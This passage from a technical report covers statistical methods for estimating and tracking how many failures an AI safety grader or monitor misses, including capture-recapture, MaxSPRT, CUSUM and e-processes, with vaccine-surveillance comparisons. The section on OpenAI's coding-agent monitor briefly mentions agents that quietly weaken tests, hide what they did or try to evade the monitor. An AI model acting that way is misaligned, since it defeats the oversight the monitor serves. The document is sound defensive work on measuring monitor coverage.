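Applying the formula to each group separately gives the correct total of 1,000, but the estimate for subtle failures then depends on five reports. The estimated total would be 900 if the grader had caught all five, and about 1,170 if it had caught three. The developer also can't separate groups it doesn't know about. A kind of failure that the grader never catches and nobody reports appears on neither list, so it doesn't affect the estimate.

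Mistakes in handling reports can also cause large errors. If staff fail to match 6 of the 36 flagged cases to the logs and record them as unflagged, the estimate rises to 900 × 40 / 30 = 1,200 failures, and the miss rate rises to 25%. Leaving unmatched reports out of the calculation is safer if flagged conversations are about as easy to find as unflagged ones. Flagged conversations may be easier to find if the developer keeps their logs for longer.

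The two lists also become dependent when the same people work on both. If an employee files a report after seeing the grader's alert, the report will match a flag. If staff investigate complaints only about conversations the grader has already flagged, the grader will appear to have caught every failure. Staff should record how each reporter discovered the failure and leave out reports that began with the grader.

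A capture–recapture estimate may be too high or too low, depending on which of these effects is strongest, and the developer can't tell which from the two lists. The estimate is most useful as a check on random sampling. If the developer estimates a miss rate of 10% from sampling but 75% from reports, it may have forgotten to account for blocking, or outsiders may be seeing a kind of failure that its reviewers don't recognise.

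### OpenAI's comparison with employee reports

OpenAI monitors its own coding agents with a language model that reads their actions and reasoning. In March 2026, the company said this monitor had flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others that nobody had reported. The monitor covered about 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic.

Every reported failure was also on the grader's list, so in capture–recapture terms R equals B and the estimated number of misses is zero. As with a clean sample, the upper limit is more informative than the estimate. That limit depends on the number of reports, which OpenAI does not seem to have published. If employees reported 10 failures and the monitor had flagged all of them, its miss rate could still be as high as 26%. With 100 reports, the limit would be 3%.

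Both limits assume that employees' reports are a fair sample of all failures, which they probably aren't. Employees and monitors are both likely to catch an agent that deletes the wrong files or argues about its instructions, but both could miss one that quietly weakens a test or hides what it did. For the reasons above, this dependence between the two makes the miss rate look too low.

The comparison also does not measure false alarms. A monitor that flagged all traffic would have flagged every reported case too, so the result is impressive only if the monitor flagged a small share of traffic.

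The comparison is still useful evidence because it could have revealed a serious gap if employees had repeatedly reported failures that the monitor had passed. The result would be much more informative if OpenAI published the number of reports, the types of failure and how employees discovered them. OpenAI could also check a random sample of unflagged runs for failures that employees don't notice. It would need separate tests for agents that try to evade the monitor, because ordinary reports may contain no examples of that.

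### Proposals for shared reporting systems

The reports a developer collects cover only its own products and come only from people willing to contact it. Several researchers have proposed wider systems. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) reviews 21 studies of American reporting systems in health, transport and digital security, and uses them to design a system for reporting "adverse events" involving AI. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a short version for policymakers, argues that governments could build such a system gradually, without necessarily creating a new agency or spending a lot of money.

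Under the proposed two-tier system, developers would have to report a narrow set of severe events, such as security breaches and failures that threaten safety. Users and companies that build on the models could voluntarily report anything less serious. Gailmard and colleagues want to start with narrow definitions because an agency with vague ones may receive more trivial reports than it can read. The agency would review the definitions regularly and widen them as it learned what mattered.

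Gailmard and colleagues stress incentives, because a company that reports its own failures may attract lawsuits and bad publicity. Their main model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the US aviation regulator. It protects pilots who report near misses from civil liability and from penalties such as a suspended licence. People who contribute to the AI Incident Database, a voluntary public collection, have no formal protection. Gailmard and colleagues suggest shielding AI companies that report promptly, unless they were wilfully negligent. They also suggest offering these companies benefits such as access to pooled industry-wide data.

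Where possible, reports would go to the agency that already handles the subject, so a report of a fault in an AI medical device would go to the FDA. Agencies would share reports with each other and publish anonymised data for researchers. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that such reports can't show how large a risk is without figures on how much people use each model, and they don't solve that problem.

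The mandatory tier is limited as a way to find missed failures because a developer can report only the failures it knows about. A legal duty to report could even discourage a company from looking for failures, unless the law also required it to look or protected it when it did. The voluntary tier is more promising because it collects reports from people who saw the failures directly. Reports from either tier would be more useful for checking graders if the developer added whether its grader had flagged the event at the time.

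Dai and colleagues propose what they call aggregated individual reporting, in which anyone affected by a particular AI system could report a bad experience with it. An administrator would combine the reports over time to describe how the system behaves, and would act when a certain pattern appeared. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider such as a regulator or charity.

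One example is a hospital group that collects clinicians' reports about an AI tool for writing medical notes. A single report of a wrong dose might be a fluke, but several together might show that the tool tends to make mistakes with medicines taken on a schedule. The hospital group could then warn its clinicians and tell the tool's maker. In a hypothetical example, a charity collects complaints from people denied loans by a bank's algorithm and looks for groups with unusually high rates of complaint.

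Dai and colleagues know of no public system of this kind in wide use for AI. Existing databases mostly collect news stories about many different AI systems, which makes it hard to learn much about any one of them. Some companies pay outsiders for finding flaws, through "bug bounties", but they usually handle each report separately and don't look for patterns.

Grouping reports this way works well for discovering new kinds of missed failure, because nobody has to define them in advance. But a system that does this would attract more noise than a narrow mandatory one, and organised groups could flood it with false reports. Matching reports to logs would filter out many of these, but an outside administrator has no logs and would need the developer's cooperation or users willing to share their transcripts.

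The two proposals suit different purposes. A regulator that wants to hear about every severe accident needs clear definitions and legal protection for companies. A developer that wants to know what its grader misses would learn more from many ordinary complaints, each with a conversation attached.

Both are harder to apply to open-weight models. Matias and Zhang argue that reporting should cover all the companies that adapt, host or use such a model. If a hospital runs an open model on a rented server, the hospital or the hosting company may hold the log, and either may have chosen the grader. The model's original developer could receive a complaint but could not find the conversation or look up its score.

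## Sequential tests on counts of confirmed misses

If a developer has people review a random sample of unflagged conversations every week, the number of confirmed misses will vary by chance. Sequential tests help the developer notice quickly when the grader has got worse, without raising an alarm at every random rise.

In the running example, the top-scoring 1% of unflagged conversations comprises 99,500 conversations a week, 80 of which are misses. If reviewers read 2,488 of them each week, they will find 2 misses on average. At two minutes per conversation, the reading takes about 83 hours, roughly a week's work for two full-time reviewers. Suppose the developer knows this baseline exactly and wants to find out as soon as possible if the number of misses doubles.

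### The problem with testing every week

While the grader stays the same, the weekly count of confirmed misses follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2, so reviewers will find 5 or more misses in 5.3% of weeks. A developer who investigates every such week will average 2.7 false alarms a year. The chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.947⁵², or 94%.

A stricter cut-off prevents most false alarms but makes the test slow to detect a real increase. If the developer raises an alarm only when a week has 8 or more misses, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 5.5% a year. But even if the average number of misses doubles, only 5% of weeks will have that many, so the developer will wait about 20 weeks on average for an alarm.

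Adding up the weekly counts makes better use of the data, because a run of slightly high counts can be strong evidence even if no single week stands out. But if the developer tests the running total every week at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm during the year is still roughly 20% to 25%. This is lower than 94% because successive totals share most of their data.

### Wald's test

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which allows for repeated looks at the data. It compares two hypotheses: that misses are still at the baseline rate, and that they have risen to R times that rate. If reviewers have found c misses so far and expected m, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

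- c × ln R − (R − 1) × m

The developer raises a signal if the log-likelihood ratio reaches ln((1 − β)/α), and concludes that there is no increase if it falls to ln(β/(1 − α)). α is the accepted chance of a false alarm, and β is the accepted chance of overlooking a real increase. With α at 5% and β at 10%, the limits are 2.89 and −2.25.

The expected number of misses can differ between conversations. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* describes a version of the test for hospitals that adjusts for each patient's predicted risk. A developer could similarly estimate the chance of a miss at each grader score, then add up these chances across the sampled conversations to get the expected total.

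The weakness of Wald's test is that the developer has to choose R in advance. Suppose reviewers have found 130 misses where they expected 100. A test for a 20% increase gives 3.7, which is a signal. A test for a doubling gives −9.9, so the developer would conclude that nothing had changed. The second test can only choose between no increase and a doubling, and a 30% increase is closer to no increase.

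The Vaccine Safety Datalink is a network of American health plans that monitors vaccines with the CDC. Davis (2013) recalls in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* that its team tested a new childhood vaccine for both a 20% increase in risk and a doubling, and the two tests gave opposite results. Martin Kulldorff, a statistician on the project, then developed a test that estimates the size of the increase from the data.

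### The maximized test

Kulldorff's maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, uses whichever value of R fits the data best. The Poisson version follows from Wald's formula:

- the log likelihood ratio is c × ln R − (R − 1) × m
- its slope with respect to R is c/R − m, which is zero when R = c/m
- substituting c/m for R gives m − c + c × ln(c/m)

The statistic is zero whenever c is no larger than m, because the developer is only looking for increases. Suppose the true number of misses has doubled and reviewers find 3, 5, 4, 3 and 6 misses in the first five weeks:

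| Week | Misses so far (c) | Expected so far (m) | Statistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 1.55 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 2.32 |
| 4 | 15 | 8 | 2.43 |
| 5 | 21 | 10 | 4.58 |

The developer signals when the statistic reaches a critical value. For a given plan, this is the value that the statistic has only a 5% chance of ever reaching during the plan if the grader has not changed. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2017) provides tables of exact critical values. To use them, the developer must choose two numbers in advance.

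The first is the maximum length of surveillance, T, measured in expected misses. At 2 expected misses a week, a 50-week plan has a T of 100. A longer plan allows more chances for a false alarm, so it needs a slightly higher critical value. Doubling T from 100 to 200 raises the critical value by about 4%.

The other is the minimum number of misses, M, needed for a signal. With no minimum, the critical value for a T of 100 is 3.95, and a single miss in the first eight reviews would produce a signal. Kulldorff and Silva recommend a minimum of 4, which lowers the critical value to 3.64. Ruling out signals from one or two early misses lets the developer accept slightly weaker evidence later without raising the overall chance of a false alarm.

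With a critical value of 3.64, the developer in the example signals in week 5. The threshold for a signal is 7 misses in the first week, 34 by week 10 (20 expected) and 129 by week 50 (100 expected).

These tables assume a test after every miss. A developer who tests only once a week has fewer chances of a false alarm and could use a lower critical value. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues explain how to find this value by simulation in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2022). The developer draws random weekly counts for an unchanged grader, calculates the statistic each week and records its highest value over the plan. After a million simulations, the developer sets the critical value at the level that only 5% of these highest values exceed.

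The test also assumes that results do not change after the developer has used them, which *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* calls the "anchoring assumption". Adjudication can violate this assumption, since experts may overturn a miss weeks after a reviewer reported it. The developer should therefore add a week's count to the test only once that week's adjudication is finished, even though this delays the signal.

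### How long a signal takes

If the true number of misses doubles at the start of surveillance, reviewers find 4 a week where they expected 2. The statistic then grows by an average of about

- 2 − 4 + 4 × ln 2 = 0.77 a week

At that rate it reaches 3.64 in 4.7 weeks. Kulldorff and Silva's exact calculations give an average of about 4.4 weeks. The table shows how this depends on the review budget, with a plan of 50 weeks and a minimum of 4 misses:

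| Reviews a week | Expected misses a week | Critical value | Average weeks to signal if misses double | Average weeks to signal if misses rise by half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,244 | 1 | 3.46 | 8.4 | 20 |
| 2,488 | 2 | 3.64 | 4.4 | 14 |
| 4,976 | 4 | 3.80 | 2.3 | 8 |

Weekly testing adds roughly half a week to these times. Doubling the budget almost halves the delay. When the number of misses in this stratum doubles, 80 additional failures get through each week, so by the time of the signal about 670 will have got through with the smallest budget, 350 with the middle one and 180 with the largest.

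With a smaller budget, the developer is also more likely to overlook a modest increase. If misses rise by half, the chance that the test will signal within the 50 weeks is about 84% at 1,244 reviews a week and 98% at 2,488. The times in the last column are averages over the cases in which a signal occurs.

All of this applies only to the top-scoring stratum. The other 9,850,500 unflagged conversations contain 20 misses, so reviewing 2,488 of them each week would find one miss about every four years. The developer could not detect a doubling of these misses, but it could detect a new attack like the one described earlier, which raised the low-scoring misses from 20 to 2,000.

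With so few expected misses, a simple rule that signals on the second miss within 50 weeks is enough. An unchanged grader has a 2.7% chance of triggering this rule, and after such an attack the second miss would arrive in about four weeks on average. The rule depends on careful adjudication, because false alarms would be much more common if experts wrongly confirmed even 1 in 100,000 clean conversations as misses.

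### When the baseline is uncertain

The Poisson test treats the expected number of misses as known, but the developer has to estimate it. Suppose the developer estimates a baseline of 2 misses a week when the true baseline is 2.5. By week 50, reviewers will have found 125 misses on average, close to the 129 needed for a signal. The chance of reaching 129 by then is more than one in three, even though the grader has not changed.

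A conditional version of MaxSPRT allows for this uncertainty by comparing the new count with the historical one. Let c be the number of new misses and h the number in the historical sample. If the rate has not changed, the combined total should divide between the two periods in proportion to the number of reviews. Write e for the new period's expected share of that total and g for the historical period's share. When c is larger than e, the statistic is

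- c × ln(c/e) + h × ln(h/g)

Suppose the developer finds 21 misses in five weeks, as in the table above, but its baseline comes from just five earlier weeks, in which reviewers found 10. If the rate had not changed, the expected split of the 31 misses would be even, with 15.5 in each period. The statistic is then 2.0 instead of 4.6, because ten misses are too few to establish that the old rate was 2 a week. With a baseline of 100 misses over 50 weeks, the statistic would be 4.0. The conditional version needs its own critical value, which the developer can also find by simulation.

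The binomial version compares two groups over the same period. A developer who gives some users a new model and keeps the rest on the old one can review equal samples of unflagged traffic from both. If the miss rates are the same, each confirmed miss is equally likely to come from either model. This version uses the same formula as the conditional version, with the old model's misses in place of the historical ones.

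Changes that raise both counts in the same proportion, such as stricter reviewing, don't affect this comparison. But it needs more data, because chance affects both counts. With 2,488 reviews a week for each model, and twice as many misses on the new one, the statistic grows by about 0.34 a week. That is less than half the rate of the Poisson test, even though this comparison uses twice as many reviews. The first few misses also prove little. Kulldorff and Silva point out that the first four would all come from the new group by chance 6.25% of the time.

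### CUSUM charts for late changes

MaxSPRT is slow to detect a change that comes late, because it tests the total count since surveillance began. Suppose the grader works normally for 25 weeks and then starts to miss twice as many failures. The earlier weeks dilute the increase, and the average count takes about 12 more weeks to reach the signalling level. If the change comes after 40 weeks, the average count does not reach that level before the plan ends in week 50.

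If the developer knows when a change is due, such as the release of a new model, it can start a new test on that date. It cannot do this for an attack that begins without warning. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, a method from factory quality control, deals with this by discarding the evidence from good weeks:

- new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + this week's misses − 3)

The developer subtracts 3 because it lies between the normal average of 2 and the doubled average of 4. Wald's formula gives an ideal value of 2.9. In normal weeks the score stays near zero, and once the number of misses doubles, it rises by about 1 a week. Suppose the developer signals when the score reaches 7. The five weekly counts in the earlier example give scores of 0, 2, 3, 3 and 6, so the CUSUM has not signalled by week 5, when MaxSPRT signals.

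Designers usually describe a CUSUM chart's performance by its average run length, which is the average time until it signals. For this chart, that is about 890 weeks if the grader has not changed and about 7 weeks after misses double, whether they double in the first week or the fortieth. MaxSPRT is therefore faster at detecting a change at the start, and CUSUM is faster at detecting one that comes much later.

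MaxSPRT limits the chance of any false alarm during the planned period to 5%. A CUSUM has no planned end, so it will eventually produce a false alarm. An average run length of 890 weeks means the chance of a false alarm is about 5% in the first 50 weeks and 44% in ten years. The long-run risk with MaxSPRT is similar, because a developer who starts a new one every year for ten years has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

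Average run length suits a team that monitors a grader indefinitely and can investigate an occasional false alarm. A fixed limit on false alarms is easier to defend when a signal would have serious consequences, such as withdrawing a model. Some newer methods, including confidence sequences and e-processes, maintain such a limit even when monitoring has no planned end.

A developer could run both tests on the same counts without extra reviews. The chance of a false alarm in the first 50 weeks would then be at most about 10%.

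### The Vaccine Safety Datalink

MaxSPRT has been tested most thoroughly on vaccines. Leite (2018) found 31 systems that monitored vaccine safety in near real time, of which 44% used the Poisson version and 24% the binomial version. The best-documented system is the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which began in 1990 and has run routine weekly monitoring since 2005.

According to Davis, each health plan keeps its patients' records behind its own firewall and sends only five to ten variables a week, such as the number of people vaccinated and how many of them had a particular illness, by age and sex. Researchers often wanted more detail, but Davis argues that frequent reporting was possible only because the team resisted adding to the list. Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues (2007), in *Real-time vaccine safety surveillance for the early detection of adverse events*, describe the first use of the system,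 on a meningitis vaccine for adolescents. They compared the number of illnesses with the number in matched patients from the same period and with the number expected from past records.

The system's best-known success concerns MMRV, a single vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and varicella (chickenpox). American regulators licensed it in 2005, and in 2006 a federal advisory committee recommended it over separate MMR and varicella injections. Trials had shown more fevers with MMRV, but nobody knew whether it also caused more febrile seizures (convulsions brought on by fever).

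*Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures* (Klein, Fireman and colleagues, 2010) describes how the Datalink detected the seizure risk. Each week, the team compared seizures in the 42 days after vaccination with the number expected from earlier MMR recipients. By August 2007, after about 43,000 doses, MaxSPRT had produced a signal. Further analysis showed that the seizures clustered 7 to 10 days after vaccination, when the risk was about twice as high as after separate injections. The team told the committee in February 2008, and the committee withdrew its preference for MMRV.

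The team then continued until 83,107 children had received MMRV. Seizures in the 7-to-10-day window were 1.98 times as common as after separate injections (confidence interval 1.43 to 2.73), or one additional seizure for every 2,300 doses. Staff read the available medical charts for seizures the computer had found and confirmed 87% as febrile. Comparing the children with themselves at other times gave a similar result, so differences between the groups were unlikely to explain the increase.

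*Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of monitoring five vaccines in the Datalink, each for five to seven outcomes. Nine of the ten signals, all except the one for MMRV, turned out to be spurious. If each of the 25 to 35 combinations of vaccine and outcome had a 5% chance of a false alarm, fewer than two false alarms would be expected. Yih and colleagues attribute the spurious signals to chance and several faults in the data, including imprecise baselines, changes in how doctors coded illnesses, and unsuitable comparison groups.

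An error in the baseline can also hide a real difference. When the Datalink team tested its method on old data, an older whooping-cough vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what earlier studies had led the team to expect. Davis explains that recorded seizures had become more common over time, probably because the health plans had improved their data collection. Once the team allowed for this trend, the newer vaccine had the lower risk. A developer could make the same mistake if its reviewers became better at recognising failures just as it installed a new grader.

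Finding no signal was sometimes useful too. Several people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, after receiving the new meningitis vaccine, but the Datalink found no increase in the syndrome. Davis writes that this reassured federal agencies and allowed vaccination to continue, although a firm answer needed a much larger study.

MaxSPRT has also worked in a test on a few drugs. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a study that applied it to six years of records from about eight million people. MaxSPRT detected the known risks of four out of five drugs and gave no signal for two drugs chosen as harmless comparisons.

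False signals remain a problem in newer systems. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (2025), a review by Pfizer staff, cites a fivefold increase in Guillain-Barré syndrome soon after the shingles vaccine Shingrix was introduced, but the increase did not last as monitoring continued. Only 6 of the 18 vaccine studies in the review followed up their initial analysis with a more rigorous one. The review also notes that some "near real-time" Datalink studies waited 12 weeks for records to become complete.

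### The Bayesian critique

*Bayesian Safety Surveillance with Adaptive Bias Correction* (Bu, Schuemie and colleagues, 2023) criticises MaxSPRT for requiring a fixed schedule and for treating the data as unbiased. It proposes a Bayesian alternative that updates the probability that the risk has increased as data arrive, and signals when that probability exceeds a threshold such as 95%.

The Bayesian method can be faster. Suppose the developer in the earlier five-week example starts with a weak prior for the ratio of misses to the baseline (a gamma distribution with shape and rate 1). With the same counts, the probability of an increase is 65% after the first week, 93% after the second and 97% after the third. The developer would signal two weeks earlier than with MaxSPRT.

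But even if the grader hasn't changed, the probability would also cross the 95% threshold in far more than 5% of years, for the same reason that weekly tests at the 5% level produce too many false alarms. If the prior is right, the probability means the same thing however often the developer looks, but the frequency of false alarms depends on the number of looks. A developer who wants to limit false alarms therefore has to simulate how often the threshold produces them.

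Bu and colleagues simulated two years of monthly tests of a harmless vaccine to show the effect of a fixed schedule. MaxSPRT gave a false alarm in 4.6% of simulations when the planned length was correct, 6.6% when the plan was for one year but testing continued for two, and 4.0% when the plan was for three years but testing stopped after two. In the last case, the test was stricter than necessary. These effects are small, and a longer plan raises the critical value only slightly, so a developer who is unsure how long testing will last can plan for longer.

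Bias is the more serious objection. To measure it, researchers use "negative controls", outcomes that the vaccine is not believed to cause, such as a bruised toe. Any signal for one of these is presumably false. Schuemie and colleagues tested 93 such outcomes after a 2009 swine flu vaccine, with nine monthly looks at the data. They also tried a correction that estimates the typical bias from the negative controls and raises the critical value to allow for it:

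| Method | False signals, compared with past patients | False signals, compared with the same patients at other times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No adjustment | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| MaxSPRT only | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Bias correction only | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

The choice of baseline mattered more than the choice of test. When past patients were the comparison, correcting for bias reduced false signals more than MaxSPRT did, and only using both brought the false-signal rate close to 5%. There was little bias to correct when patients served as their own comparison.

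Bu and colleagues included a similar correction in their Bayesian method and tested it on six databases covering more than 360 million patients. They reported that MaxSPRT gave false signals about 27% of the time and the Bayesian method about 5%. The Bayesian method also detected real increases better when both methods had the same rate of false signals. But MaxSPRT had no bias correction in the comparison that produced the 27% and 5% figures, and when Schuemie and colleagues added one, its false signals also fell to about 5%. The difference between those figures is therefore not a fair measure of what Bayesian statistics contributes.

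A developer could use types of failure that a change should not have affected as negative controls. If it retrains the part of its grader that detects weapons instructions, for example, misses of harassment should stay at their usual rate. A rise in misses of both types would suggest that the baseline or the reviewers had changed. At 2 confirmed misses a week, though, most types would have too few for this check to reveal anything except a very large bias.

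## Continuous monitoring with few human labels

The tests in the previous section are suitable only if monitoring has a planned end date or an eventual false alarm is acceptable. Confidence sequences and e-processes limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long monitoring lasts. Researchers have combined these methods with model labels to reduce the number of human reviews, but the model labels help little when miss rates are very low.

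### A bet against the baseline

In the running example, 1 in 1,244 of the top-scoring unflagged conversations is a miss. Suppose the developer opens an imaginary account with $1 and bets against the claim that the rate is still that low. The account doubles each time reviewers confirm a miss and loses 1/1,243 of its value each time they find a clean conversation. If the claim is true, the gains and losses cancel on average, so the bet is fair.

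The account can therefore grow large only by luck or because the claim is false. In a fair game, the chance that luck ever turns $1 into $20 is at most 5%, even if the game never ends. If the chance were higher, a player who stopped at $20 would profit on average, which is impossible in a fair game. In general, the chance of ever reaching $1/α is at most α, a result called Ville's inequality.

With c misses found and m expected, the account holds

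- 2ᶜ × e⁻ᵐ dollars

The five weekly counts in the previous section (3, 5, 4, 3 and 6 misses, with 2 expected each week) would take the balance to $1.08, $4.69, $10.15, $10.99 and $95.21. The developer would signal in week 5, as with MaxSPRT, but without having set an end date.

Statisticians call such an account an e-process. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an e-value as a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the claim is true, and an e-process as a series of e-values that never exceeds the balance of some fair game.

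The logarithm of this account is the quantity in Wald's test for a doubling, so the account has the same weakness. If misses rise by only 30%, it typically shrinks by about 18% a week. The developer can avoid this by splitting the dollar between several bets, and the game stays fair because an average of fair games is also fair. With a third of the money in each of three accounts that multiply by 1.3, 2 and 4 at every miss, the developer would have $36 by week 5. The developer can also choose the size of each bet based on earlier results, as long as they set it before seeing the next result.

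A confidence sequence comes from running one account against every possible miss rate and ruling out each rate whose account reaches $20. The true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever being among those ruled out. With bets that double at each miss, the lower limit on the average number of misses per week after t weeks is

- (c × ln 2 − ln 20) / t

By week 5 the lower limit is 2.3 misses a week, which excludes the baseline of 2. An ordinary 95% lower limit would be 2.8, but it is valid for only one look at the data. The limit here is lower because it stays valid however often the data are checked.

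These guarantees require fair odds. Sadhuka and colleagues bet on whether an AI agent's run will fail, using the score another model gives each step, but they have to estimate the odds from labelled runs. Because those estimates may be wrong, they set the threshold using a set of successful runs instead of relying on 1/α. They record the highest balance reached in each run and choose a threshold that few of the runs would have crossed. This limits how often the method stops a successful run, but not how many failing runs it misses.

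### The risk-monitoring rule

The developer of a grader has a similar problem, because it has to estimate the baseline. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, allow for this by putting a bound on each side of the comparison:

1. Measure the baseline on a labelled sample and compute an upper confidence bound, U.
2. As new labels arrive, compute a lower confidence sequence, L, for the running risk, which is the average risk since monitoring began.
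3. Raise an alarm if L > U + ε, where ε is the increase the developer is willing to tolerate.

Risk here means the average of a bounded loss. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the risk in unflagged traffic is the residual rate. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error chances, for example 5% if each is 2.5%. The rule assumes that the labelled items are independent, but the traffic may drift in any way. A developer who wants to detect proportional increases can use L > (1 + ε) × U instead, or replace the right-hand side with a fixed maximum rate.

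Allowing for an uncertain baseline can delay an alarm by weeks or even years. Suppose the developer found 100 misses in 50 baseline weeks. The upper bound on the baseline rate is 2.43 misses a week, and if the true rate then doubles from 2 to 4, an alarm will take about 9 weeks even with the best choice of bet. If the developer also tolerates a 10% increase, it will take 13 weeks. With a perfectly known baseline and no tolerance, it would take 4.8 weeks. If the baseline came from only five weeks and 10 misses, the upper bound would be 3.7, and a doubling would take over five years to detect. The conditional version of MaxSPRT wastes less information because it compares the baseline and current counts directly.

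### Bounds for rare failures

The choice of bound matters even more. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of numbers between 0 and 1, gives a margin of

- √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of labels and δ is the accepted chance of error. For a margin of 1 in 100,000, about the residual rate in the example, and δ of 2.5%, n is about 18 billion. Reviewers would have to read all the unflagged conversations for 35 years.

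Hoeffding's inequality needs so many labels because it allows for the worst case, in which half the items are failures. When failures are rare, the results vary much less, so an exact binomial bound, which uses the number of misses found, gives the same margin with about 770,000 reviews. In the top-scoring stratum, a margin as large as the baseline rate takes about 9,500 reviews, or four weeks' work at 2,488 a week.

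Podkopaev and Ramdas prefer bounds that adapt to the variance, because Hoeffding's bound is loose when losses vary little. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) developed the tightest of these for small samples in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, but it assumes that the average stays constant. For traffic that drifts, Podkopaev and Ramdas use an "empirical Bernstein" bound. In their simulations, 1,000 baseline labels gave a margin of about 2.5 percentage points. That is easily narrow enough to detect a 5-point fall in accuracy, but it is 2,500 times the residual rate in the running example.

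Even the empirical Bernstein bound is slow for rare failures. With a known baseline, it would take at least 9.7 weeks to detect a doubling of the failure rate in the top stratum, twice as long as the betting account that uses counts would take. The developer also has to enter each review separately. The bound treats every entry as a number that could be anywhere between 0 and 1, so if the developer entered one average per week, detection would take at least 88 years. The count-based account suits this task better and also remains valid when the rate drifts.

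### Combining model labels with human ones

Prediction-powered inference uses a model to label many items and people to label a few, then uses the human labels to correct the model's average. Suppose a model labels 10,000 answers and marks 12% as wrong. People check a separate random sample of 500 answers and find 10% wrong, while the model marks 13% of the same 500 as wrong. The model's figure is about 3 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 9%.

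A setting η controls how much the estimate depends on the model:

- estimate = human rate on the few + η × (model's rate on the many − model's rate on the few)

At η = 0, the model has no effect on the estimate. At any other value, the two model terms cancel on average because both samples come from the same traffic, so the estimate is right on average however bad the model is. A good model makes the estimate more precise because chance differences between the small sample and the rest of the traffic affect the model's labels and the human labels in the same way.

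Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, put this estimate into Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule:

1. Before monitoring starts, compute the upper bound on the baseline from human and model labels together.
2. At each time step, collect a few human labels and a larger batch of model labels.
3. Choose η from earlier steps only. The best value is the covariance between human and model labels, divided by the variance of the model labels and by (1 + n/N), where n and N are the numbers of human-labelled and model-labelled items.
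4. Compute the step's estimate and average it with all earlier ones.
5. Subtract the margin from an empirical Bernstein bound to get the lower bound on the running risk.
6. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the baseline's upper bound plus the tolerance.

Choosing η from earlier steps keeps the estimate unbiased, because the new labels cannot influence their own weight. The limit on false alarms then holds regardless of the model's accuracy, as long as the human labels are correct.

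The correction widens the range of possible results from [0, 1] with human labels alone to [−η, 1 + η], and a wider range means a wider margin. The model labels speed up detection only if they reduce the variance enough to make up for this.

### The language-model experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model, as it answered questions from five public benchmarks on general knowledge, medicine and common sense. At each time step, the method received one question with its true answer, which stood in for a human label, and 15 questions that another model graded. From step 200, the researchers introduced harder questions, chosen because a larger model got them wrong. They capped the chance of a false alarm at 25%.

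The true running risk passed the tolerated level at step 280. The prediction-powered monitor raised its alarm at about step 500, so it had used about 500 true labels and 7,500 model labels by then. The version with only true labels raised its alarm at about step 530, so the prediction-powered monitor needed about 30 fewer true labels.

The alarm came earlier with a better grading model. On average, it came at step 509 with the weakest of five graders, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. Choosing η from the data triggered the alarm 11 to 21 steps earlier than fixing η at 1. When the researchers left the questions unchanged, the share of runs with a false alarm stayed below the target of 15% throughout.

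The experiment supports the method for common errors, though the saving is modest. Even with GPT-4.1 as the grader, the alarm came 170 steps after the risk passed the limit. Newer models would presumably grade such questions better, but they would not solve the problems that arise when failures are rare.

### How much model labels help when misses are rare

In the best case, with plenty of model labels, prediction-powered inference reduces the variance of the estimate by the square of the correlation between human and model labels. For rare misses, this is roughly the share of misses that the model recognises, multiplied by the share of its marks that are correct. The second factor is small when nearly everything is clean. The table assumes that a second model wrongly marks 0.1% of clean conversations:

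| Share of the grader's misses that the second model recognises | Reduction in variance, top-scoring 1% | Reduction in variance, all unflagged traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 38% | 0.8% |
| 55% | 17% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 0.7% | 0.01% |

A 38% reduction is worth having, since it matches the effect of doing about 1.6 times as many human reviews. But the second model may well miss the same failures as the grader, because language models' errors are correlated. In the extreme case, a developer who used the grader itself as the second model would gain nothing. The grader has already labelled every unflagged conversation clean, so the model terms would all be zero and only the human labels would count.

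The wider range removes much of the remaining gain. Zhang and colleagues give an approximate formula for the detection delay. For a doubling in the top-scoring stratum, with 15 model labels per human label and a known baseline, the formula gives 8.4 weeks if the second model recognises 90% of the misses and 9.9 weeks if it recognises 55%. It gives 9.7 weeks with human labels alone. The simple count-based account takes 4.8 weeks and uses no model labels.

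The method would also need different settings. Zhang and colleagues estimate η from the last 60 steps, each with one human label. In the top-scoring stratum, a set of 60 human labels contains no miss 95% of the time. The estimated covariance is then zero, so η is zero and the monitor does not use the model.

A developer with a good second model can learn more from it by having people read every conversation it marks, as well as the random sample. If the model recognises 90% of misses, it will mark about 171 conversations in the top stratum each week, and 72 of them will be misses. If those misses doubled, the increase would be obvious within a week.

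### The cost of a running average

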